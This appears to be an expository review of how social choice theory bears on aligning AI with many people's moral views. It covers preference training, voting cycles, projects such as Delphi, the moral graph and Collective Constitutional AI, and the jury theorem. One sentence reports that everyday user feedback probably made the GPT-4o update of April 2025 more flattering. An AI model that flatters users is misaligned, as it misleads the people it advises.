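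The other possibility is to choose at random. Nash learning, which can mix answers, would give each answer in the three-person cycle a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, it mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. If one answer beats every rival by 51 to 49, the model always gives that answer, so minorities gain nothing from the randomness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a closely related rule under its older name in voting theory, maximal lotteries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between voting theory and these training methods still rest on preprints.

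Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine a simpler lottery, which picks one user at random and follows that user's views. Nobody gains by lying, and if everyone agrees, the model does what they all want. The advice will be consistent if the system draws one person for a whole conversation. If it draws a new person for each question, it could combine Ana's view of seriousness, Carla's view of the benefits and Ben's advice. Even with a single draw, two people with the same problem may get opposite answers by luck, and an extreme view held by 1 per cent of users will guide 1 per cent of conversations. Many people would accept a lottery for a scarce kidney, where everyone has an equal claim. A lottery is harder to defend for moral advice, because a user who asks whether to report someone wants a reason.

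### The dispute over AI training

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) used Arrow's and Sen's results to argue that no unique voting rule can align an AI system democratically, and that a model trained on everyone's feedback will always violate some of each user's private ethical preferences. He recommended that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for narrower groups. Publishing the rule is a good idea because much can depend on it. But a narrower group helps only if its members agree more, since majority preferences can form a cycle with just three people.

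Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't work. In it, two people rank three answers to the question of whether a political party is fascist. One prefers a neutral answer, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other prefers "not fascist", then neutral, then "fascist". Mishra lets the second person's preference decide two of the pairs and concludes that the result is inconsistent. But the second person's ranking is consistent with both decisions and with the only preference the two people share, neutral over "fascist". A widely used chatbot's answer about a party is also hardly a private matter.

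Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable. They also list ways preference training differs from an election. An election has a few fixed candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In preference training, the possible answers are unlimited, each annotator compares only a few of them, and the reward model must score answers that nobody has seen. Some conditions from voting theory therefore need rewriting, and others, such as the rule that an option most people rank first must win, have no clear equivalent.

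These differences don't remove the underlying conflict. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves theorems like Arrow's for procedures that use only a sample of people and issues, and shows that the impossibility arises exactly when the possible outcomes have a cyclic structure. Qiu also finds that when every issue is a yes-or-no question, majority voting matches nearly as many people's opinions as possible. But the resulting answers may contradict each other unless the developer allows only consistent combinations.

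A trained reward model also can't produce a cyclic ranking, because its scores are numbers. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that the scores must break at least one of his other conditions, and they may break more than necessary. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that standard methods fail basic tests when the reward model has to build its scores from a fixed set of features. Given two answers, such a model can give the lower score to the one everyone prefers. The Borda count never does this, so the failure comes from the limits of the reward model and not from disagreement between people. The same paper offers new training rules with stronger guarantees, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends this research to systems in which the votes come from written principles instead of people.

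Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why preference training works so well in practice if it fails these tests. They answer that it does respect majorities under plausible assumptions. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this result assumes a single evaluator labels each comparison. Real datasets are often labeled this way, but such data can't show how a larger group would have divided on the same comparison. The result therefore offers limited reassurance about moral questions on which users disagree.

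Dong and colleagues also show that the problem depends on how finely a reward model distinguishes between answers. The model scores a numerical description of each answer. If the description is too coarse to separate "talk to him" from "let it go", both get the same score, which removes the cycle but also the difference between them. A finer description preserves the difference but exposes disagreements that no set of scores can fit. When they tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Reward models that distinguish more finely between answers may therefore make some conflicts between users harder to ignore.

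List and Pettit's theorem may matter more for chatbots than Arrow's. The Bradley–Terry formula compares answers to the same question, and it doesn't link the scores for one question to the scores for another. If users asked separately whether the fraud was serious, whether reporting would do good and whether to report, the majority's answer could get the highest score each time. The model would then have learned the contradictory views in the table. Training on one question might influence the model's answers to the others, but the formula doesn't require those answers to be consistent.

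### How often cycles occur

Liu and colleagues simulated populations that ranked three answers, with every mix of the six possible rankings equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6 per cent of them. More answers create more opportunities for cycles, since ten answers contain 120 groups of three and a hundred contain 161,700. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, assuming each person's ranking is drawn independently from a random process in which every order is possible. Real opinions have more structure. If most people think of the answers as running from lenient to strict, cycles should be much rarer.

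Some cycles are also harmless to a developer who needs only the best answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, so the developer can use the fourth. Under their assumptions, however, the chance that such a winner exists also falls towards zero as the number of answers grows.

There is little evidence from real data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. But the "voters" were measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, so the result doesn't show how people disagree about ethics. A subject also counted if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. Dong and colleagues used human preferences but didn't report how many cycles those preferences contained.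 The conflict they measured can occur without a cycle, because majorities can fit a single ranking while their sizes don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. None of these studies counted cycles in people's moral judgments, which would require many people to compare the same answers.

### What the theorems rule out

Arrow's theorem and List and Pettit's theorem both concern procedures that must work for every possible combination of views. They rule out, for example, a systematic vote on each moral statement that gives everyone equal weight and always produces consistent results. A particular group could still share a consistent ethics. If Carla came to think that a padded receipt was serious, for instance, the majority would accept both premises and the advice to report.

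A group that still disagrees can also get a consistent result if it accepts the drawbacks of one of the workarounds. It might then have several consistent results to choose from, as the 23 voters did, and it couldn't use consistency alone to decide whether to report the colleague, talk to him or let it go.

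## What have attempts to build a shared ethics from individual views produced?

Several teams have collected moral views from hundreds to millions of people and tried to combine them into one ethics. Such an attempt can succeed at predicting what people would choose, at getting them to agree, or at changing a model that the public uses, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. A system could correctly predict that three people will split two to one without bringing them any closer to agreement, and a group could agree on a rule that no developer adopts.

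| System | What people supplied | How it combined their views | What the main tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on learned models, 2017 | Choices between two car accidents | Averaged a model of each person | Whether the average matched a vote of the individual models |
| Delphi, 2021 | Judgments of everyday situations | Trained one model on all of them | Whether it predicted judgments it had not seen |
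| Moral graph, 2024 | Interviews, and votes on which of two values is wiser | Linked the values according to the votes | What participants thought of the process |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Written opinions and criticisms | Held a vote using predicted rankings of draft statements | Whether people liked the statements and moved closer together |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023–24 | Proposed rules, and votes on them | Kept the rules with broad support | How a model trained on the rules behaved |
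| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | Rankings of AI answers | Compared the rankings with the company's own rules | Where the public and the rules disagreed |

Most of these systems used language models much weaker than today's, so their clumsier mistakes are poor evidence about what current models could do. But developers can still use the same methods to combine people's views.

### A vote among a million fitted models

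Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and hit a wall, killing all three people inside, including a young girl, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing against the light. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to build a system that could make such decisions itself. They intended it only for cases that neither technology nor the law resolved.

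The system describes each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women or dogs would die and whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. It then estimates 23 weights, β, for each visitor. The probability that this person prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x chosen over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn a difference between two scores into a probability. This closely resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, except that every person has their own scores. Next, the system averages the weights of all 1.3 million people. In a new dilemma it picks the outcome that scores highest on the average weights, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.

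Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the average model stands in for the population, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The Borda count and most other common rules all accept the outcome with the highest average score. The 23 voters in the earlier example got different advice from different rules because their disagreement hadn't been averaged out before the vote. The average model treats people as if they shared one set of weights and differed only by random noise. Majorities in such a population can't form a cycle, even if the majorities among the real visitors do.

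Noothigattu and colleagues tested the average by comparing it with a Borda count based on the separate models. The two picked the same outcome in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Both methods used the same fitted models, so this agreement shows only that averaging lost little information. It does not measure how accurately the system predicts people's choices, because nobody knew what 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas.

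The individual models were also based on little data. Visitors made about 14 choices each on average, fewer than the 23 weights the system had to estimate. Noothigattu and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true weights of 20 invented voters, who chose among five options. With 30 choices from each voter, the system found the group's real winner 84.3 per cent of the time when outcomes had ten features, but only 74.6 per cent when they had 20. They expected much of the noise to cancel out across a large population. That is plausible for the average, but it does not help a person who wants the system to represent her own view.

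Better data seems to help a lot. In a later project, some of the same researchers asked a few dozen people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, how it should distribute donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These people also knew the subject well, whereas few visitors to Moral Machine had ever faced a choice between two fatal accidents.

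The list of features also limits what people can vote on. Moral Machine's features included gender and profession, which many people think should not decide who lives. Its features did not include how likely or severe an injury would be, so visitors who cared mainly about risk could not express that.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this kind of averaging treats a minority. They imagined a majority and a minority, the members of each sharing one set of weights, and looked only at choices on which the two groups disagree. A minority of 30 per cent gets its way in less than 30 per cent of these disputes.

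The reason is geometric. A set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and only the arrow's direction affects which option scores higher. The average arrow lies between those of the two groups, and

minority's share of disputes = angle between the average and the majority / angle between the two groups.

If the groups disagree on half of all choices, their arrows are at right angles, and a minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of the disputes. The minority's share falls as disagreement grows, to about 13 per cent when the groups disagree on five choices in six.

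Strategic voting makes things worse. If the majority cares somewhat more about loyalty than about harm, it can exaggerate that preference just enough to cancel the minority's influence and bring the average to exactly the position the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues show that the two groups don't always reach a stable point, where neither would gain by changing its report, but that whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

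That result assumes that each group acts as a unit and can report its weights directly. A million strangers making a dozen choices each could hardly coordinate that precisely. The finding about honest voters is more troubling because it doesn't depend on coordination. It also applies to newer methods that add up people's weights, such as Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, although limits on how much a group may lose could offset some of the damage.

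### Delphi and 1.7 million judgments

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) gathered 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations and trained one language model, Delphi, on them, without trying to model individuals. A user could type in any situation and get a short verdict. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

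On situations it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the judgment in the dataset 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then one of the best language models. This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict common moral reactions, including how they change with small details, but it is not evidence that the people who supplied the judgments agreed, or that they would accept Delphi's verdicts on harder cases.

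Delphi received more than four million queries, and within days of its release its developers had to add a disclaimer to the website. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors could quite easily get it to produce racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi also rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. These spending verdicts are consistent with one another, but they would suit a very rich family better than a poor one.

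Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was biased and inconsistent. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they also said it struggled with acts that might be illegal. Being in a hurry, for instance, should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might, and many people would forgive a parent who stole to feed hungry children. To handle such cases, a system has to distinguish the reasons that can override a rule from those that can't, which is hard to learn from a collection of short verdicts.

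A deeper criticism disputes that Delphi only describes people's moral views. Jiang and colleagues called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts what people judge to be right without claiming that they are correct. They drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to build an ethics from many people's judgments and later added principles of justice that could override popular beliefs. Delphi implemented only the first part, building from judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that giving moral verdicts is normative whatever the designers intend. A description of a population's ethics would be expected to include conflicting judgments, but a system that gives one verdict has to take a side.

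This criticism seems right about the public website. If a survey found that 55 per cent of people were against reporting a colleague, a user could see that this was a description of opinions and that nearly half disagreed. Delphi's answer that something is "wrong" reads as advice, and users can't see the disagreement. In the journal version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) noted that millions of people already rely on AI systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions.

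### A graph of values and the people who rank them

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, took almost the opposite approach, collecting a small amount of detailed information about what people value. They wanted to get past opinions such as "abortion is murder" or "her body, her choice" to the concerns behind them. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

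GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should respond. It asked for personal stories and role models, and especially for what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of real interest and chances to guide people towards their passions. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card. The system merged cards that seemed to express the same value, and 95 per cent of people felt the merged version still represented them well.

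Next, participants compared other people's values by reading three stories each, also written by GPT-4, each about a person who had switched from one value to another in a certain context. They then judged whether the person had become wiser. If most participants said yes and few thought the change went the wrong way, the system drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. In the parenting case, for example, an arrow runs from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity.

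The system uses PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the best values for each context. A value scores well if people judged it wiser than other high-scoring values. If one group thinks B is wiser than A and another thinks C is wiser than B, C gains from both judgments, even if nobody compared it with A. This only makes sense if the judgments don't form cycles, and Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, which they ignored.

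Participants liked the process. About 89 per cent felt well represented, 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also tried Polis, an online tool where people submit short comments and vote on each other's, with two similar samples of 300 people. The moral graph did better on every relevant question about trust and representation. The comparison somewhat favours the moral graph, because its inventors ran the test and a personal interview is probably more engaging than a list of comments.

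The 89 per cent figure reported by Klingefjord and colleagues needs care because their paper describes it in two different ways. They showed participants their own value next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that their own was in a fair position. Elsewhere the paper presents the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. But a participant could accept that their value had lost fairly and still think it was the best one.

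The cross-party finding has less support than the rest. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reported many cases in which Republicans and Democrats favoured different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. It gave no percentage, though it did say that disagreement over direction had eliminated only two of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider. But 500 people with three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows. After a split by party, many arrows would rest on votes from a handful of people on each side.

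### What "wiser" measures

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in some context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer has to choose by the second. Perhaps the first makes clear what the second was really about, or balances it against other concerns. This definition doesn't rely on an ultimate moral theory, and it gives people a more specific question to answer than which value they prefer.

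But participants judge the values through a story that GPT-4 has written to make the change look like plausible moral progress. GPT-4 first identifies what both values were "really about" and then explains why the new one serves that purpose better. A participant who says that the character became wiser may be endorsing the new value or may just find the story convincing. The researchers accept that GPT-4's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how far a persuasive story can sway people. For each pair of values, they could test this by writing an equally good story about the opposite change and showing it to different participants.

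The method also avoids some disagreements by changing the question. In an interview printed in the paper, a Christian participant began by saying the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. After several questions, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. When GPT-4 asked again, she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended with no visible change to the card. The winning value in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasizes personal conscience. It may be a good guide for a chatbot, but it leaves out both her verdict on abortion and her view of other religions.

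This explains how the graph could show agreement on such a divisive topic. People agreed about what a chatbot should consider when it talks to the girl, though they still disagreed about abortion. Such agreement could be very useful for a model that has to advise strangers. In the expense case, Ana, Ben and Carla might all agree that the model should help users think through how serious the harm is and whom a report would affect, but they would still need to know whether to report the colleague.

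Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the graph would identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of these, or about 13. As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is promising, but a single value expressed by about 13 people can't show that the method generally finds the best-informed view.

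The researchers also tested whether the values would apply to new situations. Participants choosing wise values for their own question picked cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for a different one 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are broad enough to sound sensible almost anywhere, which would make them less useful for settling a particular case.

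Neither report describes a model trained on the graph, although the researchers planned to train one. The Meaning Alignment Institute, whose work OpenAI funded, warned that participants had judged only the process and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences some of them disliked.

### Statements that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, is designed to find common ground in a small group. Participants privately write their opinions on a social or political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner by comparing the drafts in pairs. Participants then criticise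 the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a new version.

This use of a personal model differs from the one in the Moral Machine project. The predictions only determine which draft people see, and people then decide for themselves whether they like it. A bad prediction therefore wastes a draft but doesn't permanently misrepresent anyone's views.

The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators about 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. Of the systems described here, this one has the best evidence of bringing people's opinions closer together, though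 the change was modest and the statements mostly concerned public policy.

A group statement also differs from a shared ethics, because each statement comes from a separate discussion and the method doesn't require one group's conclusions to fit another's. Ana, Ben and Carla might all sign a statement that a colleague deserves a hearing before anyone reports him, while another group might sign one that employees should report every suspected fraud at once. A model that learned from both statements would have to reconcile them.

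### Public rules for a deployed model

Other projects have asked the public for rules and used at least some of them. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They began the project in 2023 and published a full paper in 2024. Participants used Polis, which groups people by how they vote and picks out statements with broad support across groups. Anthropic turned these statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training.

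About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The researchers trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. This is evidence that public rules can shape a working model without making it less capable. But that model was an experiment, and the public's list did not replace the company's. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

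The rules were often vague. Klingefjord and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, list comments that the process identified as shared values, including that the AI "should always do the right thing" and that it "should be fun". One of the resulting principles told the model to choose the response with the most good qualities. People who otherwise disagree can support such a rule because each can read their own view into it. Another comment said that the AI should not give advice, which would settle what to tell Carla in a way few users want. The criticism that the rules were vague is fair, although the list also contained more definite proposals, such as one that the AI should actively correct historical injustices.

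Vague rules also give power to whoever interprets them. If the public's rule is to do the right thing, the model interprets what that means for expense fraud using views from the developer's earlier training. The moral graph is more specific, since every winning value comes with a context and a list of things to consider, but it has had less influence on the models people use.

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study of public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to contested requests, and the company compared their rankings with those implied by the document. The rankings largely matched, and OpenAI's staff turned the differences into proposed changes. The company adopted some and held back others, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular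 audiences.

This gave the public some influence over the rules for a widely used product, but the company chose the questions, wrote the proposed changes and decided which to accept. A veto may be justified, since a popular rule can still be dangerous, but it means that the final document doesn't come from the public's views alone. Changing the Model Spec also changes only what the company intends the model to do, and users notice a difference only if training makes the model follow the new text.

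### From organised exercises to everyday corrections

All these projects collected views in organised exercises, where the organisers chose the topic and people usually knew they were being asked for a moral or political opinion. In everyday use, by contrast, Carla corrects the model when its advice about her colleague annoys her, and Ana, who liked the same advice, says nothing. Few other users will ever ask about the same case. A Borda count needs many people to compare the same options, and a moral graph needs them to compare the same values, but ordinary use of a chatbot produces neither kind of comparison.

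In the Community Alignment dataset, several people judged the same answers, but they were recruited annotators, not users reacting to advice about their own lives. Methods that learn from real users' replies, such as those of Jin and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues, have mostly been designed to produce more helpful or better-fitting answers. In the best-documented case of everyday feedback affecting a widely used model, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the feedback probably helped make the model more flattering.

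Developers could use corrections to start an organised consultation. If thousands of users objected to advice about petty fraud, a developer could ask some of them for their reasons and put the resulting values to a representative sample. Klingefjord and colleagues propose something similar, replacing GPT-4's invented stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations. That would make the comparisons less artificial. But the chatbot may have persuaded the user to change her mind, and the graph would then record the chatbot's influence as a gain in wisdom.

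## Would an ethics that people agree on be morally sound?

Even if chatbots had no influence on people's answers, and the method for combining those answers worked perfectly, the resulting ethics could be wrong. In a slaveholding society, nearly everyone might believe that some people are fit only to serve, that they can be owned, and that owners may do as they like with their property. These beliefs could be consistent with one another, people could apply them the same way in every case, and the majority's preferences might never form a cycle. A model that learned from these people's corrections would give consistent advice, including on how to recover a runaway slave, and almost everyone would approve of it.

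One could object that real defences of slavery relied on false claims, such as that enslaved people couldn't govern themselves, which better information would have undermined. But a slaveholder can give up every false claim and still hold, without getting any fact wrong, that some people's interests count for less. A better objection is that the enslaved never agreed, but it depends on the moral view that everybody's agreement matters, which the slaveholders reject without contradicting themselves. Even the consent of the enslaved wouldn't show that slavery was right, since people who learn from birth that they deserve a low position may come to accept it.

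Coherence is therefore not enough to make an ethics morally sound. Agreement might still be evidence of the right answer, or it might give permission to act on an answer that may be wrong.

### Whether a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician after whom voting cycles are named. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance p of being right, and the voters err independently. If n is an odd number of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

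the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time.

| Each person's chance of being right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
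|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | about 98% |
| 40% | 35.2% | about 2% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judgments to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make a correct majority more likely. If the coin is biased the other way, more tosses make a correct majority less likely. A developer who polled the slaveholding society about slavery would therefore be more likely to get the wrong answer as they asked more people. It is also hard to tell which row of the table applies to a moral question. Later test results can show whether a panel of doctors made the right diagnosis, but there is no such test for whether to report a colleague.

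Some critics reject an earlier step of the argument, because they think moral questions have no correct answers for voters to find. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem can apply even if the correct answer depends on human thought. The answer could be something a society has already worked out, such as what colleagues owe one another, as long as it doesn't depend on the vote. If the correct answer were whatever the majority decided, the majority would be right by definition.

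Voters also have to judge the same thing. If Ana rates an answer by whether its advice is right and Ben rates it by whether he enjoyed reading it, their combined ratings don't measure either one.

Where the theorem does apply, it can help a developer choose between voting on the reasons and voting on the advice. Suppose the colleague's fraud is serious and reporting it would do good, so the right advice is to report it. If 101 people are each right 60 per cent of the time about each reason, independently, the majority is right about both reasons about 96 per cent of the time. But each person accepts both reasons, and so favours reporting, only 36 per cent of the time. In a vote on the advice alone, a majority would therefore favour reporting less than 1 per cent of the time. Voting on the advice can be more accurate if people are better at sensing whether to report someone than at judging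 the reasons one by one.

### Shared culture and a shared adviser

The weakest assumption is that people err independently. People who have never met can make the same mistake because they grew up with the same ideas about loyalty or read the same misleading report.

Suppose a culture's ideas help people on 70 per cent of moral questions, and each person is right on those 75 per cent of the time. On the other 30 per cent the ideas mislead people, and each person is right only 25 per cent of the time. Overall, each person is right 60 per cent of the time, as in the first row of the table. But a majority of a million people would be right on only 70 per cent of questions and almost certainly wrong on the rest.

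Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this in 2013. Suppose voters' errors are independent except for the effect of common influences, and those influences help at least as often as they mislead. Then a very large group is right when the influences help, and half the time when they push neither way. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, so consulting many people is worthwhile, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole culture encourages, which is presumably what happened with slavery.

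A chatbot that everybody consults would be another common influence. One older version of the jury theorem includes an "opinion leader" whose judgment each voter copies with some probability, and the same arithmetic works for an AI adviser. Let the adviser and the users each be right 60 per cent of the time, and let c be the chance that a user copies the adviser instead of thinking independently. When the adviser is wrong, a user can be right only by ignoring it and then judging correctly, which has a probability of

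(1 − c) × 0.6.

This falls below one half when c is greater than one sixth. So if each user copies the chatbot adviser more than about one time in six, the majority of a large group will side with it even when it is wrong, and their vote will be no more reliable than the chatbot alone.

If the adviser were right 90 per cent of the time, copying it would make the majority more accurate. But the users' agreement would add nothing to the adviser's judgment, and someone would have to know that the adviser was that reliable. Giving each user a personal model might restore some independence, though models built on the same base model would probably share many of its leanings. Russo and colleagues found that models draw their moral reasons from a much narrower set of values than people do.

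Discussion between people also makes their judgments less independent, but it usually gives each of them more information and points of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the overall effect as normally positive, except where misleading evidence or a bad opinion leader dominates. An AI might have the same benefit if it told users what others had said on each side, but not if it only gave them its verdict.

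### Removing errors by people's own standards

Another possibility is to correct some of people's mistakes before combining their views. In 1972 US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and that with better information they would find it shocking and unjust. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, say that a 1976 study confirmed this. They propose using AI to apply the idea more widely, by predicting what people would say if they were not ignorant, forgetful, inattentive, confused, overly emotional or biased. Most people already criticise others for these faults, so correcting them doesn't impose an outside standard.

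Their test case is the choice of who gets a kidney. They first ask people which features of a patient should affect the choice and which should not. They then fit a model to each person's choices between patients, as in the kidney studies described earlier. Finally, they correct the model for the effects of ignorance and confusion. Researchers can measure the effect of ignorance by giving people different amounts of information and seeing whether their answers change, and the effect of confusion by varying how many features people have to consider at once.

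Bias is harder to address. Nearly all the participants in an early survey said that race should make no difference, so the researchers can leave it out of the descriptions. But a postcode can reveal a patient's race, and to detect this indirect bias the system needs data on race, even though it mustn't use that data in its decisions.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to choose a recipient. He could compare his choice with the prediction of an AI trained on hundreds of his judgments and corrected in this way. If they differed, he would have a reason to think again or ask a colleague. The method could help Carla too. She might say that friendship shouldn't affect whether she reports someone, yet forgive eight in ten padded receipts from friends and three in ten from everyone else. A system that detected this pattern could show her that she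 was breaking her own rule.

However, the method removes only the errors that people would accept as errors. Slaveholders would have listed race among the features that should count, and the correction might have made them apply it more consistently. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do require impartiality, and a slaveholder who would object to being enslaved arguably fails a standard that he applies to others. This argument works against anyone who accepts that the standard covers everybody, but the slaveholder denies that it does.

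Deciding when an emotion is excessive also takes a moral judgment, because an angry person can fixate on a single fact and sometimes that fact is the one that matters.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make modest claims for their proposal. They treat the corrected judgments as evidence of what is right, which can still mislead, and they had not tested all the corrections they suggest. They call the general method "artificial improved democracy" because it starts from public opinion and tries to remove common mistakes. They would also combine the individual models into models of groups, but they say it isn't clear how best to do so. Some worry that people who rely on such a system would lose their own moral skills. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say this danger is overblown and that the benefit of fewer moral mistakes would outweigh it. They offer little support for this beyond a comparison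 with drivers who trust satellite navigation, which isn't very reassuring because many such drivers can no longer find their own way.

### Working judgments and principles into agreement

Correcting Carla by her own standards leaves those standards unchanged, but reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed, allows her to revise them. She begins with her considered judgments, which Rawls defined as those a person makes when well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgments. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, she revises whichever seems weaker, until her judgments and principles agree.

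Carla might start with two judgments, that nobody should report a padded taxi receipt and that somebody must report a forged safety certificate. She tries the principle that one should report a colleague only if he puts people in danger. Then she thinks of a manager who secretly keeps part of a junior employee's wages. He puts nobody in danger, but she is sure that someone should report him. She can drop that judgment or widen the principle to include serious losses to people who can't afford them. If she widens it, she may have to reconsider the receipts, at least if her employer is a small business struggling to pay its staff.

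Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, another encyclopedia entry, distinguishes narrow and wide versions of the method. The narrow version fits principles to a person's initial judgments with only small changes. In the wide version, which most philosophers prefer, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could finish the wide version, because there are always more arguments to consider, but people can do more or less of it.

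The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in her starting judgments gives no reason to think them credible, so the method might only produce a consistent fiction. Someone who began with an unshakeable belief that random killing was a duty could still hold it at the end. Knight compares this person to a scientist committed to creationism who reaches absurd conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure. The comparison is fair up to a point. Wide reflection would expose a slaveholder to arguments he might never otherwise hear, and it's hard to see how hearing fewer of them would make his view more credible. But critics can often confront a scientist with an experiment he can't explain away, while they can offer a slaveholder only further judgments, which he can reject.

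People who start from different judgments may also reach different equilibria. T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher, replies that conscientious reflection doesn't guarantee that someone's conclusions are justified. If Ana and Carla still disagreed, they could trace their reasoning back to where it diverged and ask which of them had made the better decision there. If neither could find a fault, both views might be equally justified. Scanlon considers this a form of pluralism, since it can be objectively true that two views have equal support. That may be right, but a developer would still have no reason to prefer one view for everybody.

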